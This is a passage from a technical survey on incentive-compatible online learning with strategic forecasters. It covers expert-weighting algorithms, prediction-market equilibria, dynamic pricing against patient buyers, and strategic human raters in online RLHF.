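With a step size of 0.0048 and a selection probability of 0.02, a loss of 0.25 becomes 0.19. The correction compensates for the curvature that the straight line leaves out. The factor in brackets is fixed before the expert reports, so the expert's next weight is still linear in its loss and honesty is still optimal for the next round. The regret falls to order $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$. In the theorem as printed, each expert's minimum selection probability is four times too small to satisfy the lemma the theorem relies on, but correcting this changes only the constants.

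*Incentive-compatible Bandits* also gives an algorithm, LB-Prod, that doesn't divide by the selection probability. The learner takes weight from the selected expert in proportion to its observed loss and shares that weight among all the experts in proportion to the squares of their weights. For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, its regret bound is about 2,800, compared with about 6,700 for the original bandit version of the Weighted-Score Update. A third algorithm's regret grows only logarithmically in T when each expert's losses come from a fixed distribution and one expert is clearly the best.

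All three make honesty optimal only for an expert's weight in the next round. Their updates, like the Weighted-Score Update, depend nonlinearly on the current weights, so the argument does not extend to weights in later rounds. The best proven rate for forward-looking experts is still worse by a factor of about $(T/K)^{1/6}$, which for ten experts is about 3 over 10,000 rounds and about 7 over a million. Komiyama and colleagues could not determine whether this gap is avoidable.

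They show that one extra report per round closes the gap. The learner follows its chosen expert as usual but also asks a second expert, picked at random, for a report that it uses only for scoring. That second expert can then serve as the candidate for that event in all later lotteries. Redrawing only the penalty is enough to preserve truthfulness, and the regret returns to order $\sqrt{TK}\,\log T$. If experts charge a fixed fee per report, the learner pays twice as much each round.

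## Experts who respond to one another over time

The guarantees for Hedge and for the lotteries assume that an expert's report does not affect what its rivals report later. On a real panel, reports may well affect later ones, because experts can see each other's past reports and learn from or react to them.

### Fixed plans and reactive ones

Frongillo and colleagues hold the rivals' reports fixed, so their experts in effect all move at once, even though the rounds happen in sequence. Komiyama and colleagues relax this assumption slightly. Their experts may be unsure what their rivals will report, and the rivals may have reacted to anything that happened before the current round. But each expert must still believe that its current report won't affect its rivals' future reports.

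In a sequential game, experts can follow contingent plans, such as reporting 0.6 unless a rival reported above 0.8 in the previous round. Frongillo and colleagues left such plans out because they are hard to combine with preferences that change from round to round. They conjectured that the limit on misreports would still hold if experts used such plans, but no proof seems to have appeared by December 2026.

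Taken literally, the conjecture is false. Suppose two experts start with equal weights under Hedge, and expert 1 wants to be selected after two events. Expert 1 gives the first event a probability of 0.5 and is certain that the second will not happen. Expert 2 reports 0.5 on the first event. On the second, it reports 1 if expert 1 reported 1 on the first, and 0 otherwise. If expert 1 is honest on both events, the two experts have equal losses and its final weight is 0.5. If it reports 1 on the first event and is honest on the second, it loses 0 if the first event happens and 1 if it doesn't, while expert 2 loses 0.25 on the first event and 1 on the second. With a step size of 0.05, expert 1's final weight is then 0.516 if the first event happens and 0.503 if it doesn't, so it gains either way.

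No other opening report does as well against this rival. A best reply cannot be strictly dominated, so a report 0.5 away from the belief is not strictly dominated at any step size. The published proof does not cover this case because it lowers an extreme report while holding the rivals' reports fixed, and here the rival's report changes too. The same rival also gives expert 1 a reason to misreport under the penalty lottery (FPL-ELF), where opening with 1 raises expert 1's chance of selection from 50% to about 53%.

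The rival in this example acts irrationally, however, because it ruins its own second forecast for no benefit. If experts expect each other to play rationally, backward induction shows that honesty is best under the lottery in every round. In the last round, honesty is strictly best for every expert, whatever happened before. Nothing an expert does in the second-to-last round can therefore change its rivals' last reports, so honesty is best in that round too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

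The same argument is much weaker for Hedge. In the last round, each rival stays within $\eta/2$ of its belief, so an expert's earlier report can change a rival's last loss by at most about $2\eta$. A misreport of size $d$ raises the expert's own expected loss by about $d^2$, so a misreport of up to roughly $\sqrt{2\eta}$ could benefit the expert in the second-last round. With a step size of 0.0048, that is about 0.1. One round earlier the limit grows to about 0.6, and before that the argument gives no limit. Actual reactions should be far smaller, because one round's result changes a rival's best report under Hedge only by an amount of order $\eta^2$. The conjecture may well be true of sensible experts, but a proof would need to use their expectations about each other, not dominance alone.

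### When a rival's first result predicts the rest

Even if experts don't respond to one another, an expert may believe that a rival's results in different rounds are connected. Such a belief violates belief independence, the assumption behind the lottery's guarantee. A weak expert that can win only if its rival does very badly should plan for that case, as an earlier section described. An expert about as strong as its rival should instead plan for the rival to do well, because it will win easily if the rival does badly.

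A three-event contest under I-ELF, the lottery that awards one point per event, shows how much this matters. With two experts, expert 1 wins each point with probability $\frac12(1 - \ell_1 + \ell_2)$, where $\ell_1$ is its own loss and $\ell_2$ its rival's. Expert 1 gives the first event a probability of 0.5. It thinks the rival will report 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, independently of the outcome. Expert 1 is sure of the last two events and will forecast them perfectly. It believes the rival will also forecast both perfectly if the rival gets the first event right, and will get both completely wrong otherwise.

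If the rival gets the first event wrong, expert 1 wins both later points and is selected whatever it reported first. If the rival gets it right, expert 1 wins each later point with probability 0.5, and the first point decides the contest half the time. Expert 1 should therefore choose its first report as if the rival will be right. The probability that the rival reports 1 and the event happens is 0.4, and the probability that it reports 0 and the event does not happen is 0.1. Given that the rival is right, the event therefore has probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

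| Expert 1's first report | Chance of selection if the rival starts well | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 43.75% | 71.9% |
| 0.8 | 46% | 73.0% |

Expert 1 does best by reporting 0.8, although its belief is 0.5. A myopic expert with the same beliefs would honestly report 0.5, because the later events would not matter to it.

Under FPL-ELF, every draw is uncertain, so a poor rival always has some chance and the distortion takes longer to develop. If the same beliefs cover 100 later events instead of two, expert 1's best first report is about 0.67, and with 400 it is about 0.80, so the effect does not fade as the game gets longer. Komiyama and colleagues argue more generally that an expert should minimise its expected loss conditional on the rival being competitive. Their text describes the rival as competitive after a large first loss, but in their example a large first loss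 means large later losses, so a rival of ordinary strength is competitive after a small one.

This can happen even when the events are unrelated. It is enough that expert 1 does not know how skilled its rival is and has some idea which way the rival will lean. From expert 1's point of view, a good first forecast by the rival then makes good later ones more likely. Belief independence requires each expert to have settled views about its rivals' skill before the game starts. But learners use these algorithms because nobody knows in advance which experts are skilled, so the assumption is least plausible in the early rounds, when experts know least about each other.

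### Rivals who learn from reports

Experts may also learn about the events from each other's reports. Suppose a series of independent events all have probability 0.9, which only expert 1 knows, and its rival copies expert 1's first report for the next ten events. If that report is honest, the rival predicts as well as expert 1 from the second round on. If it is wrong by $d$, it raises expert 1's expected loss by $d^2$ once and the rival's by $d^2$ ten times. Reporting 0 therefore adds 0.81 to expert 1's expected loss and 8.1 to its rival's, so expert 1 does far better than by reporting honestly, under either Hedge or the lottery.

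A sensible rival would notice that the events were happening and stop copying, and a suspicious one would not copy in the first place. Working out what happens when everyone allows for lies requires solving for an equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is best given the others' and each draws the right conclusions from what it sees. Economists and computer scientists have done this for prediction markets.

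In a market scoring rule, an automated market maker designed by the economist Robin Hanson, traders take turns changing one public probability. Once the outcome is known, a trader who moved the probability from x to y receives the score of y and pays the score of x. With the logarithmic score, the profit is $\ln(y/x)$ if the event happens and $\ln\frac{1-y}{1-x}$ if it does not. A trader who trades only once maximises its expected profit by moving the probability to its own belief. A trader who will trade again might first mislead the others and then profit by correcting the probability.

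*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) studies when traders reveal their information honestly. In its basic game, Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again, and each has one private piece of information, called a signal. Alice's last trade is always honest because she has no later trade to profit from. By then she has worked out Bob's signal from his trade, so the final price reflects both signals.

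Two successive trades together earn exactly what a single trade from the starting price to the final price would earn. Alice and Bob's joint profit is therefore the same whatever Alice does first, so she wants her first trade to leave Bob as little profit as possible. Her best first trade depends on how their signals are related.

In one case, the fact is already settled and each signal is a separate, imperfect clue to it. For instance, a factory has used either good or poor materials in a batch, and each customer knows whether their own product broke. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely and each trader's clue is right 80% of the time. If Alice trades honestly at once, she earns 0.193 on average and Bob earns 0.127. If she waits until her last turn to trade, their average earnings swap. Each clue makes the other less valuable, so Alice does best by trading on hers before Bob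 trades on his.

In the other case, the signals are independent and together determine the outcome, as votes determine an election. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a separate fair coin, and the event is that both show heads. If Alice trades honestly first, she earns 0.216 and Bob earns 0.347. If she waits until Bob has traded honestly, she earns 0.347. Bob's coin is much more informative once he knows hers, so her honesty mostly benefits him.

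| | Alice's profit if honest at once | Alice's profit if she waits |
|---|---|---|
| Two clues to a settled fact | 0.193 | 0.127 |
| Two coins that decide the event | 0.216 | 0.347 |

Chen and colleagues prove that both patterns hold generally under the logarithmic score. When signals are independent given the true state, honest trading is the only equilibrium, provided each signal carries some information and different signals lead to different beliefs. This holds for any finite number of traders and trades, and when trading never ends. When signals are unconditionally independent, honesty is not an equilibrium, and if trading can go on forever, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of trades. Many real cases meet neither condition, so the theorems do not cover them. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) describes the distinction as one between substitutes, which make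 it worthwhile to trade early, and complements, which make it worthwhile to bluff.

A trader who will trade only once and can choose its turn prefers to go first if the traders' signals are conditionally independent given the outcome, and second if the signals are unconditionally independent.

The coin game shows why experts in that setting would not always be honest. If Bob trusted Alice, she could see tails and still move the price from 0.25 to 0.5, as if she had heads. If Bob had heads, he would then move it to 1, and Alice would move it to 0 for an unlimited profit. Bob therefore cannot trust her completely. Chen and colleagues solve a version in which Alice must either be honest or act as if she had heads, whatever her coin shows. For fair coins, she is honest two-thirds of the time and acts as if she had heads the other third. If Bob has heads and Alice's move signals heads, he raises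 the price only to 0.75. Her average profit is 0.288, more than she would earn by always being honest.

In that version, Alice must change the price. If she can leave it unchanged, there is also an equilibrium in which she does so and earns the full 0.347, as long as Bob draws suitable conclusions from any unexpected trade. This agrees with a more general result for two traders and three trades. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) shows that the best plan Alice could commit to in advance is also part of an equilibrium without commitment, up to a negligible error.

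The favourable market results do not carry over to an online learner. In the market, Bob earns money only for improving on the price that Alice left, so copying her earns him nothing. Hedge and the lotteries score each expert on its whole forecast, so a rival who copies a good forecaster's method gets as much credit as the forecaster for every later event, even if their information is of the kind that makes market traders honest. Experts report at the same time, which prevents copying within a round but not between rounds, so an expert with a lasting advantage has a reason to hide it.

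### One forecaster judged over time

A forecaster may also issue several forecasts of the same event as it learns more. Deb, Pai and Said (2018), in *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, ask how a client should use these forecasts to decide whether to hire the forecaster. Their example is a politician who watches a pollster through one election before hiring a forecaster for the next. The client pays nothing for the forecasts, so hiring is the only reward it can offer.

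In their basic model, the truth is equally likely to be high or low, and the forecaster is equally likely to be good or bad. In each of T periods, the forecaster privately receives a signal that matches the truth with probability $\alpha_g$ if the forecaster is good and $\alpha_b$ if it is bad, where $\frac12 < \alpha_b < \alpha_g < 1$. It reports each signal as it arrives, honestly or not. The client then sees a public outcome that matches the truth with some probability, possibly 1. The client gains 1 from hiring a good forecaster and loses 1 from hiring a bad one, while the forecaster wants only to be hired. The client announces its hiring rule in advance, and the rule must be deterministic.

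Suppose a good forecaster's signals are right 90% of the time and a bad one's 60%, there are three periods, and the outcome always reveals the truth. If the client could see the signals, it would hire only when all three were right, since a bad forecaster is more likely than a good one to get exactly two right. It would hire 73% of good forecasters and 22% of bad ones. But a forecaster who knows this rule will repeat its first signal three times, because mixed reports would never get it hired. The client then hires 90% of good forecasters and 60% of bad ones.

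Deb and colleagues prove that the client can do no better than to pick one date, ask which outcome the forecaster thinks more likely, hire the forecaster if that outcome occurs, and ignore every other report. If the hiring rule involves no randomness, a complete sequence of reports gets the forecaster hired under both outcomes, one or neither. Every forecaster would send a sequence that led to hiring under both, so a useful rule must make each sequence a bet on one outcome. If some early reports settled the bet while others left it open, a forecaster who was still unsure would send the ones that left it open, since waiting for another signal does no harm. The bet must therefore close at the same time for every forecaster.

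The best date is often well before the event. With the numbers above and a longer horizon, the client's chances of hiring are:

| Signals received before the prediction | Good forecaster | Bad forecaster | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 60.0% | 30.0 points |
| 3 | 97.2% | 64.8% | 32.4 points |
| 5 | 99.1% | 68.3% | 30.9 points |
| 7 | 99.7% | 71.0% | 28.7 points |
| 21 | 100.0% | 82.6% | 17.4 points |

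Everyone knows the answer by the end, so a late prediction hardly distinguishes good forecasters from bad ones. The client should ask for a prediction when the good forecaster's advantage is greatest, which here is after the third signal.

Randomizing the hiring decision helps because it lets the client make waiting less attractive. In the three-period example, the best rule lets the forecaster predict after the second signal or wait for the third. A correct prediction after the second signal gets it the job for certain, while a correct prediction after the third gets it the job with probability 5/6. A forecaster whose first two signals agree predicts at once. One whose signals conflict has a 50% chance of getting the job if it predicts at once. Waiting gives a bad forecaster the same chance (0.6 × 5/6) but raises a good one's to 75%. Under this rule, the client hires 94.5% of good forecasters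 and 60% of bad ones, a gap of 34.5 percentage points. Deb and colleagues show that randomizing always helps when the horizon is at least two periods longer than the best date for a single prediction.

The single-prediction result holds even if the client makes no promise. In one equilibrium with the same result, the forecaster reports at random on all dates but one, so the client has no reason to listen on those dates. The result also extends to any number of forecaster types and any kind of signal, but it requires an outcome with only two possible values.

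The rule has a serious drawback for a learner that combines probabilities, because the client learns only which side the forecaster favours. A forecaster who believes 0.6 gets the job in the same cases whether it reports 0.6 or 0.99, so it has no incentive to report the right number. The model also has only one forecaster, which leaves out any incentive to study rivals. In the model, grading every update to a forecast of one event can be worse than grading one, because a forecaster who expects to be graded on its whole record will try to look consistent.

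*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies an endless series of forecasts by a single expert who wants to influence someone's decisions. The decision-maker checks whether the expert is calibrated, meaning that events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time. An expert can pass this test with vague forecasts. If half of all days have a 20% chance of rain and the other half 80%, an expert who says 50% every day passes. In general, the expert can pass by replacing groups of honest forecasts with their averages, but not by spreading forecasts further apart. If the decision-maker instead learns from average past results, the expert can always do at least as well as under the test and sometimes better.

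### Groups of experts

The guarantees for Hedge and the lotteries consider one expert at a time, so they do not rule out gains for a group whose members agree on their reports in advance. Under the highest-score rule, a group should send forecasts that are far apart, because only the best one counts. Andrew Landgraf was in effect a group of two in the Kaggle contest, because he submitted two entries.

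Under the penalty lottery, a group that wants one of its members selected should do the reverse and bring its members' reports together. Take two members with equal standings and beliefs of 0.4 and 0.8. If they report honestly, their quadratic losses add up to 0.40 if the event happens and 0.80 if it does not. If both report 0.6, the totals are 0.32 and 0.72. Their total loss is 0.08 lower either way, so they are less likely to receive a penalty point. In general, reporting their average belief lowers two members' total loss by half the squared difference between their beliefs. Members who already agree gain nothing, and honesty is still best for them.

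The gain from pooling reports is small. With ten experts, it is a 0.002 reduction in the chance of a penalty on each event. Unlike the gains from misreporting alone, it carries no risk, and the group needs no information about anyone outside it. If the learner averages the reports with equal weights, pooling does not change its forecast. But the learner can no longer tell which member had the better beliefs, so it cannot shift weight towards that member, and belief regret can grow whenever the group pools its reports.

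## Discounting, patience and slower updates

Patience does not change an expert's reports under the lotteries, and under Hedge it changes them by no more than a proven bound. Nobody has proved such a bound for the Weighted-Score Update, so the effect of patience there must be calculated case by case.

### Misreports at longer horizons

The approximate formula derived earlier for the Weighted-Score Update puts the shift in an expert's best report at

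$$p - b \;\approx\; 4\eta\, b(1-b)(b-q)(w - V)$$

where w is its weight today and V is the weight it expects in its target round. Take an expert with belief 0.7 and weight 0.1 whose rivals report 0.4 in every round, with a step size of 0.1. It expects its loss to be 0.09 lower than theirs each round, so its odds, $w/(1-w)$, grow by about 0.9% a round.

| Target round | Expected weight then | Best report today, Weighted-Score Update | Best report today, Hedge |
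|---|---|---|---|
| Next round | 0.10 | 0.700 | 0.710 |
| After 100 rounds | 0.21 | 0.697 | 0.707 |
| After 250 rounds | 0.51 | 0.690 | 0.700 |
| After 500 rounds | 0.91 | 0.680 | 0.690 |

These figures are approximations and do not come from the published papers. They leave out luck in the later rounds, which matters over 500 rounds, but roughly accounting for it changes the last row by at most about 0.001.

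Under the Weighted-Score Update, the misreport grows with the horizon and then levels off. V cannot exceed 1, so the best report never falls below about 0.677. One optimal misreport adds only about 3 millionths to the expert's expected weight after 500 rounds, and less at the shorter horizons. The misreport shrinks as the target round approaches. An expert aiming at round 500 reports 0.680 at the start, 0.690 halfway through and its true belief in the last round before the target.

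Most experts with a long horizon care about many rounds, and the formula extends to them if V becomes an average over all the later rounds. Each round counts in proportion to the value the expert puts on it times $V(1-V)$ for that round, which measures how much a small early lead is worth by then. If the expert values the next 500 rounds equally, the average is exactly halfway between its current weight and the weight it expects at the end. It therefore shades half as much as an expert that cares only about the last round, and reports 0.690.

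Discounting moves the average closer to today's weight. A discount factor $\delta$ gives an expert an effective horizon of about $1/(1-\delta)$ rounds. With $\delta = 0.9$, a horizon of about 10 rounds, the best report is 0.6998, which is practically honest. It falls to 0.696 with $\delta = 0.99$ and 0.690 with $\delta = 0.999$.

### Experts who change their plans

Some experts care about a target round that keeps moving. Suppose the expert in the table always cares about its weight 250 rounds ahead. In round 1 it reports 0.690 and plans to become more honest as round 250 approaches, ending with a report of 0.700. By round 250, however, its target has moved to round 500, where it expects a weight of 0.91, and it reports 0.690 again. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent. A constant discount factor does not produce them.

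To cover these experts, Frongillo and colleagues define a strategy as a series of plans, one made in each round. Each plan lists reports for the current round and all later ones, but the expert may submit only the first of these reports. A strategy counts as undominated only if every plan was undominated when the expert made it. The researchers' limit on misreports under Hedge applies to each plan, so an expert who changes its plan every round still reports close to its beliefs.

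### A buyer who waits for a lower price

Patience is much more harmful in some related problems. In the best-studied one, a seller offers an item to the same buyer at a new price in each of T rounds, and the buyer accepts or refuses. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) is motivated by online advertising. Ad exchanges sell space on web pages by automatic auction, and often only one advertiser bids, so the reserve price alone determines the seller's revenue.

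The buyer has a private value v for the item, between 0 and 1, and earns v minus the price when it buys. In the simplest version, v is the same in every round. The seller announces its pricing algorithm in advance, and the buyer picks the strategy that maximises its discounted earnings. The buyer's effective horizon, H, is the sum of its discount factors over all rounds. The seller does not discount. Amin and colleagues justify this difference by noting that advertisers want to reach people who have just looked at their products, and that an advertisement for a film is almost worthless long after its release.

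An ordinary no-regret algorithm does not help this seller. If the buyer accepts only prices below 0.01, the algorithm learns to charge less than 0.01, and its regret is low because no higher price would have sold anything. Amin and colleagues therefore compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer, which is vT when the buyer's value is fixed. They call the shortfall strategic regret, and it serves the same purpose here as belief regret does with experts.

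Their first algorithm starts at a price of 1 and lowers it by a factor $\beta = \sqrt{T}/(1+\sqrt{T})$ after every refusal. Otherwise the price stays the same. Over 10,000 rounds, each refusal lowers the price by about 1%. With a value of 0.5, the seller could earn at most 5,000, and the buyer's best strategies work out as follows:

| Buyer | Refusals before first purchase | Price from then on | Seller's regret |
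|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 70 | 0.498 | 52 |
| Discount factor 0.9 | 79 | 0.456 | 480 |
| Discount factor 0.999 | 310 | 0.046 | about 4,560 |

Amin and colleagues prove that the regret of this algorithm is at most of order $H\sqrt{T}$. The bound is informative only for impatient buyers. They also show that some dependence on $H$ is unavoidable, because for any algorithm the seller uses, there is a value for which its regret is at least $H/12$. A buyer who does not discount has $H = T$, so the seller's regret grows linearly and the seller cannot profit from what it learns.

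The proof reduces the repeated game to a single sale. The buyer names a value, and the seller simulates the repeated game for a buyer with that value. The seller then picks one round at random, with probabilities proportional to the buyer's discount factors, and uses that round's price and decision as the terms of the sale. The buyer's expected profit is its discounted profit from the repeated game divided by H, the sum of the discount factors, so it can do no better than name its true value. However the seller runs a single sale, it loses at least a fixed amount for some buyer value, so the regret in the repeated game is at least H times that amount. The seller cares more than the buyer about late rounds, but Amin and colleagues show that gains in those rounds cannot make up the loss.

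A short calculation raises the constant from 1/12 to $1/e$, or about 0.37. Suppose that for every x between $1/e$ and 1, the buyer's value is at least x with probability $1/(ex)$. Every price in that range earns $1/e$ on average, and no other way of selling the item once to a single buyer earns more. The average value is $2/e$, so the seller loses at least $1/e$ on average, and therefore at least that much for some value.

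Later work has closed most of the gap between the two bounds. By 2017 Alexey Drutsa had an algorithm with regret of order $H \log H \log\log T$. The latest improvement, in Zuo's *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (2026), offers the buyer two contracts instead of one price. For example, if the seller knows that the value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the first contract costs 0.32 and delivers the item with probability 0.8, while the second costs 0.42 and always delivers it. The buyer prefers the second contract if the value is above 0.5 and the first if it is below.

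The seller repeats the same menu for a whole phase and permanently stops selling if the buyer switches contracts. A buyer with value 0.55 who wants to pretend to have a lower value must take the worse contract throughout the phase, which loses them 0.01 a round. The phase is long enough for this loss to outweigh anything the buyer could gain afterwards. The seller then cuts the range of possible values to at most five eighths of its width and starts a new phase. The seller's loss per round is proportional to the width, so the total stays of order H even though the phases get longer. Zuo proves that no menu can achieve a lower order. With a constant discount factor, the regret does not grow with T, whereas a seller who posts single prices has regret of at least order $\log\log T$ even against a myopic buyer.

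### Slowing the learner down

The long phases in Zuo's algorithm are an instance of a general method. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies repeated games in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader might be a security agency that divides its patrols among several targets, and the follower an attacker. The leader has to learn the follower's payoffs from its responses. An attacker who looks ahead may choose a less attractive target today so that the agency leaves a better one unguarded later.

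The remedy is delay. If the leader ignores each response for D rounds, a response today cannot affect anything until then, and everything after that point is worth at most $\delta^D/(1-\delta)$ to the follower today. The follower will not give up more than that in the current round. To keep the sacrifice below $\varepsilon$, a delay of

$$D = H \ln\frac{H}{\varepsilon}, \qquad H = \frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

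is enough. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 70 rounds, and with 0.99 it is about 920. The follower then behaves almost myopically, and the leader can use an algorithm designed for myopic followers.

That algorithm must tolerate responses that are slightly wrong. An attacker who is nearly indifferent between two targets loses almost nothing by switching, but the switch may matter a lot to the agency. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore design a search that keeps a margin of error around every response. For n targets, its regret is of order $n(\log T + H)$, up to logarithmic factors.

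Running D copies of a learning algorithm in rotation, so that each sees only every D-th round, delays any algorithm and multiplies its regret by at most D. Haghtalab and colleagues usually do better by filling the waiting time with safe moves. For a buyer with a fixed value, their seller tests one price in the middle of the range where the value may lie. It then charges a price that the buyer is sure to accept until the delay has passed, and then acts on the buyer's response to the test. The waiting rounds lose little revenue once the range is narrow, so the regret is of order $\log T + H\log H$. When the buyer's value varies at random, the regret is of order $\sqrt{T} + H$, up to logarithmic factors.

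The leader needs to know roughly how patient the follower is to choose the delay. If it doesn't, it can run about $\log T$ copies of its algorithm with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and combine the ranges that remain possible under each. In the security game and in pricing with a fixed value, this multiplies the H term by about $\log T$.

All of these results depend on the follower being less patient than the leader. When the two share a discount factor, the seller's best policy in the pricing problem is to choose one price and never change it, a standard result that Zuo cites. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) examines a wider class of leader–follower games with equal discounting. In some of them the leader cannot profit from learning, but an average over many games shows that it can in most.

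### Why patience ruins the seller but not Hedge

According to *Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning* (2024), regret bounds that hold against non-myopic buyers typically depend on how far ahead the buyers look. The bound for Hedge with expert advice has no such term. The difference comes from when each player incurs the loss from a deviation and when it receives the gain.

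A buyer who refuses a price loses profit in one round but gets a lower price in every later round. In the earlier example, when the price has fallen to 0.475, a buyer with value 0.5 who refuses it gives up a profit of 0.025 and lowers every later price by about 0.0047. Six later purchases make up for the lost profit. If thousands of rounds remain, the gain is hundreds of times larger than the loss, and each extra round adds to it.

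A misreport's harm and benefit both take the form of changes in the expert's expected weight in the target round. A misreport of size $d$ raises the expert's expected total loss by $d^2$, and that increase remains until the target round. For the expert in the first table who is aiming 250 rounds ahead, by the same approximation, a misreport of 0.1 lowers its expected weight in the target round by 0.00025 through higher loss and raises it by only about 0.00005 through lower variance. If the expert cared about 1,000 such rounds instead of one, both figures would be 1,000 times larger and the misreport would be just as unattractive. Under Hedge, the best misreport stays below $\eta/2$ at any distance from the target.

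An informative response hurts the buyer because the seller uses what it learns to charge the buyer more, whereas a learner uses an accurate forecast to give the expert more weight, which the expert wants.

An expert's patience becomes dangerous for the learner when one misreport can bring repeated gains. In the previous section's example, a rival copied an expert's first report for ten events, and the deception would have been even more profitable if the rival had copied it for longer.

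### What the learner can adjust

Under the Weighted-Score Update, a smaller step size reduces the misreport in two ways: it shrinks the formula's coefficient and slows the expert's expected rise. In the 500-round example, cutting $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the expert's final expected weight from 0.91 to 0.15 and the misreport from 0.020 to 0.0001. But the learner also learns more slowly, and the regret bound of Freeman and colleagues, $\ln K/\eta + \eta T$, rises from 73 to 235 for ten experts and 500 rounds. The bound is lowest, at 68, when $\eta$ is about 0.068. A learner that tunes for regret therefore already uses a fairly small $\eta$, and going much lower greatly increases the regret bound to remove misreports that were doing little harm.

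The learner can also update in batches, leaving the weights unchanged for B rounds and then updating them all at once. Under the Weighted-Score Update, an expert's weight after the batch falls linearly in each of its losses during the batch, so an expert that looks no further than the next update is honest throughout, however long the batch is. Under Hedge, the final weights depend only on total losses, so batching does not change the incentives of an expert that wants to be selected at the end unless the learner also reduces the step size.

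A learner that updates once per batch of $B$ rounds is in effect playing $T/B$ rounds with losses up to $B$ times as large, which multiplies the usual regret bound by $\sqrt{B}$. For Hedge with ten honest experts and 10,000 rounds, batches of 10 raise the textbook bound from 107 to 339. Developers who train language models on human ratings already work with batches of prompts, so part of this increase already applies to them.

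Delaying updates discourages manipulation in leader–follower games because the follower would have to sacrifice payoff in the current round for a later gain. An expert makes no such sacrifice, because its report affects its weight only in later rounds. A delay of D rounds therefore multiplies its whole reward by $\delta^D$, which leaves its best report about the same.

The delay weakens an expert's incentive to put any effort into the report. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a delay of 70 rounds, influence is worth about 1/1,600 of what it would be without the delay. Running 70 copies in rotation would also raise the Hedge bound from 107 to about 900. A learner with expert advice therefore has little reason to add delay, although delay may be unavoidable when outcomes take a long time to arrive.

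Experts who don't know when the game will stop have to consider many possible last rounds. An expert who wants to be selected at the end, and thinks every stopping time in the next 500 rounds is equally likely, has the same objective as one who maximizes its total weight over those rounds. Its best report in the example is 0.690 instead of 0.680. A constant chance of stopping after each round acts like a discount factor, so a 10% chance would make the expert almost honest. But the game would then last about 10 rounds on average, which is too short for the learner to find out who is accurate.

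If a learner tunes its step size $\eta$ to the length of the game $T$, anyone who knows $\eta$ can work out when the game ends. The version of the Weighted-Score Update that restarts with a longer assumed horizon each time avoids this.

Each restart resets every weight to 1/K, so even a patient expert's report cannot influence anything after its phase ends. A learner could therefore cap every expert's horizon at B by restarting every B rounds. But its regret bound would grow by a factor of $\sqrt{T/B}$, or from 303 to about 3,030 for ten experts and 10,000 rounds with restarts every 100. Experts would also have no reason to be careful in the last round of a phase, since the reset erases the result before it can affect any weight.

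## Raters with long horizons in online RLHF

Developers of language models also rely on experts whose reports they cannot fully check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, from online RLHF, which collects new comparisons as the model changes. In online RLHF, a developer can give more weight to raters with good records, so raters have a reason to consider how their current reports affect their influence in later rounds.

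### Raters as experts

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe online RLHF as a game between a learner and K raters. It lasts T rounds, each perhaps a week long, and a round runs like this:

1. The learner draws m prompts, and the current model writes two answers to each. Every rater privately holds a probability that the first answer is the better one, and reports a probability that may differ from it.
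2. The learner averages the reports using the raters' weights and trains the model on the averages. The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the model to the preferences while penalising it for moving far from a reference model.
3. The learner releases the model, finds out from customers' experience which answer in each pair was really better, and updates the weights.

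Hao and Duan call this a dynamic Bayesian game. It is dynamic because a report in one round affects weights in later rounds, and Bayesian because no rater knows the others' preferences. Each rater tries to maximize the sum of its weights over the T rounds. The learner's goal is low belief regret, which is its regret compared with the rater whose true preferences turn out most accurate.

According to Hao and Duan, developers usually give all raters equal weight. If one of five raters is always right and the other four are always certain and wrong, the average is 0.8 away from the truth on every prompt, a squared loss of 0.64, while the best rater has zero loss. Because the learner never shifts weight to the best rater, its regret grows linearly with T.

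The median does no better in their model. It uses only the middle report, so raters who want weight try to send that report. If everyone else reports 0.3, a rater who reports anything else is not the median and gets no weight. So it is an equilibrium for all raters to send the same report, whatever that report is and whatever they believe. Even if the raters were honest, the learner would have linear regret, because the middle rater may be wrong while another is always right.

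Their own rule multiplies each rater's raw weight by a factor that falls with its average quadratic loss over the batch:

$$w_{i,t+1} = w_{i,t}\left(1 - \frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(p_{ij,t}-r_{j,t})^2\right), \qquad \eta = \frac{2}{3}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{T}}$$

Here $p_{ij,t}$ is rater i's report on prompt j, and $r_{j,t}$ is 1 if the first answer proved better and 0 otherwise. Hao and Duan prove that regret is at most $3\sqrt{T\ln K/2}$ if the raters are honest. The proof uses the fact that the total raw weight is at least the best rater's raw weight and shrinks in every round at a rate that depends on the weighted average loss.

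For five raters and 100 rounds, the bound is 27, or 0.27 a round. A learner that labelled every pair 0.5 would lose 0.25 on each prompt, so the bound is uninformative at this length. It first drops below 0.25 a round after 116 rounds for five raters and after 332 rounds for 100 raters, which would take more than six years with weekly updates.

The simulations suggest that the rule works faster than the bound implies. Hao and Duan used Reddit posts as prompts and had a model write two summaries of each, but they generated the raters' preferences and the true preferences at random. With 5 raters, 100 rounds and 50 prompts per round, the weights came to reflect the raters' accuracy. With 100 raters, the average regret per round fell towards zero as the number of rounds grew, but it did not under the equal average or the median. Because the raters were synthetic, the simulations can't show whether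 real raters would be honest.

### Honesty over many rounds

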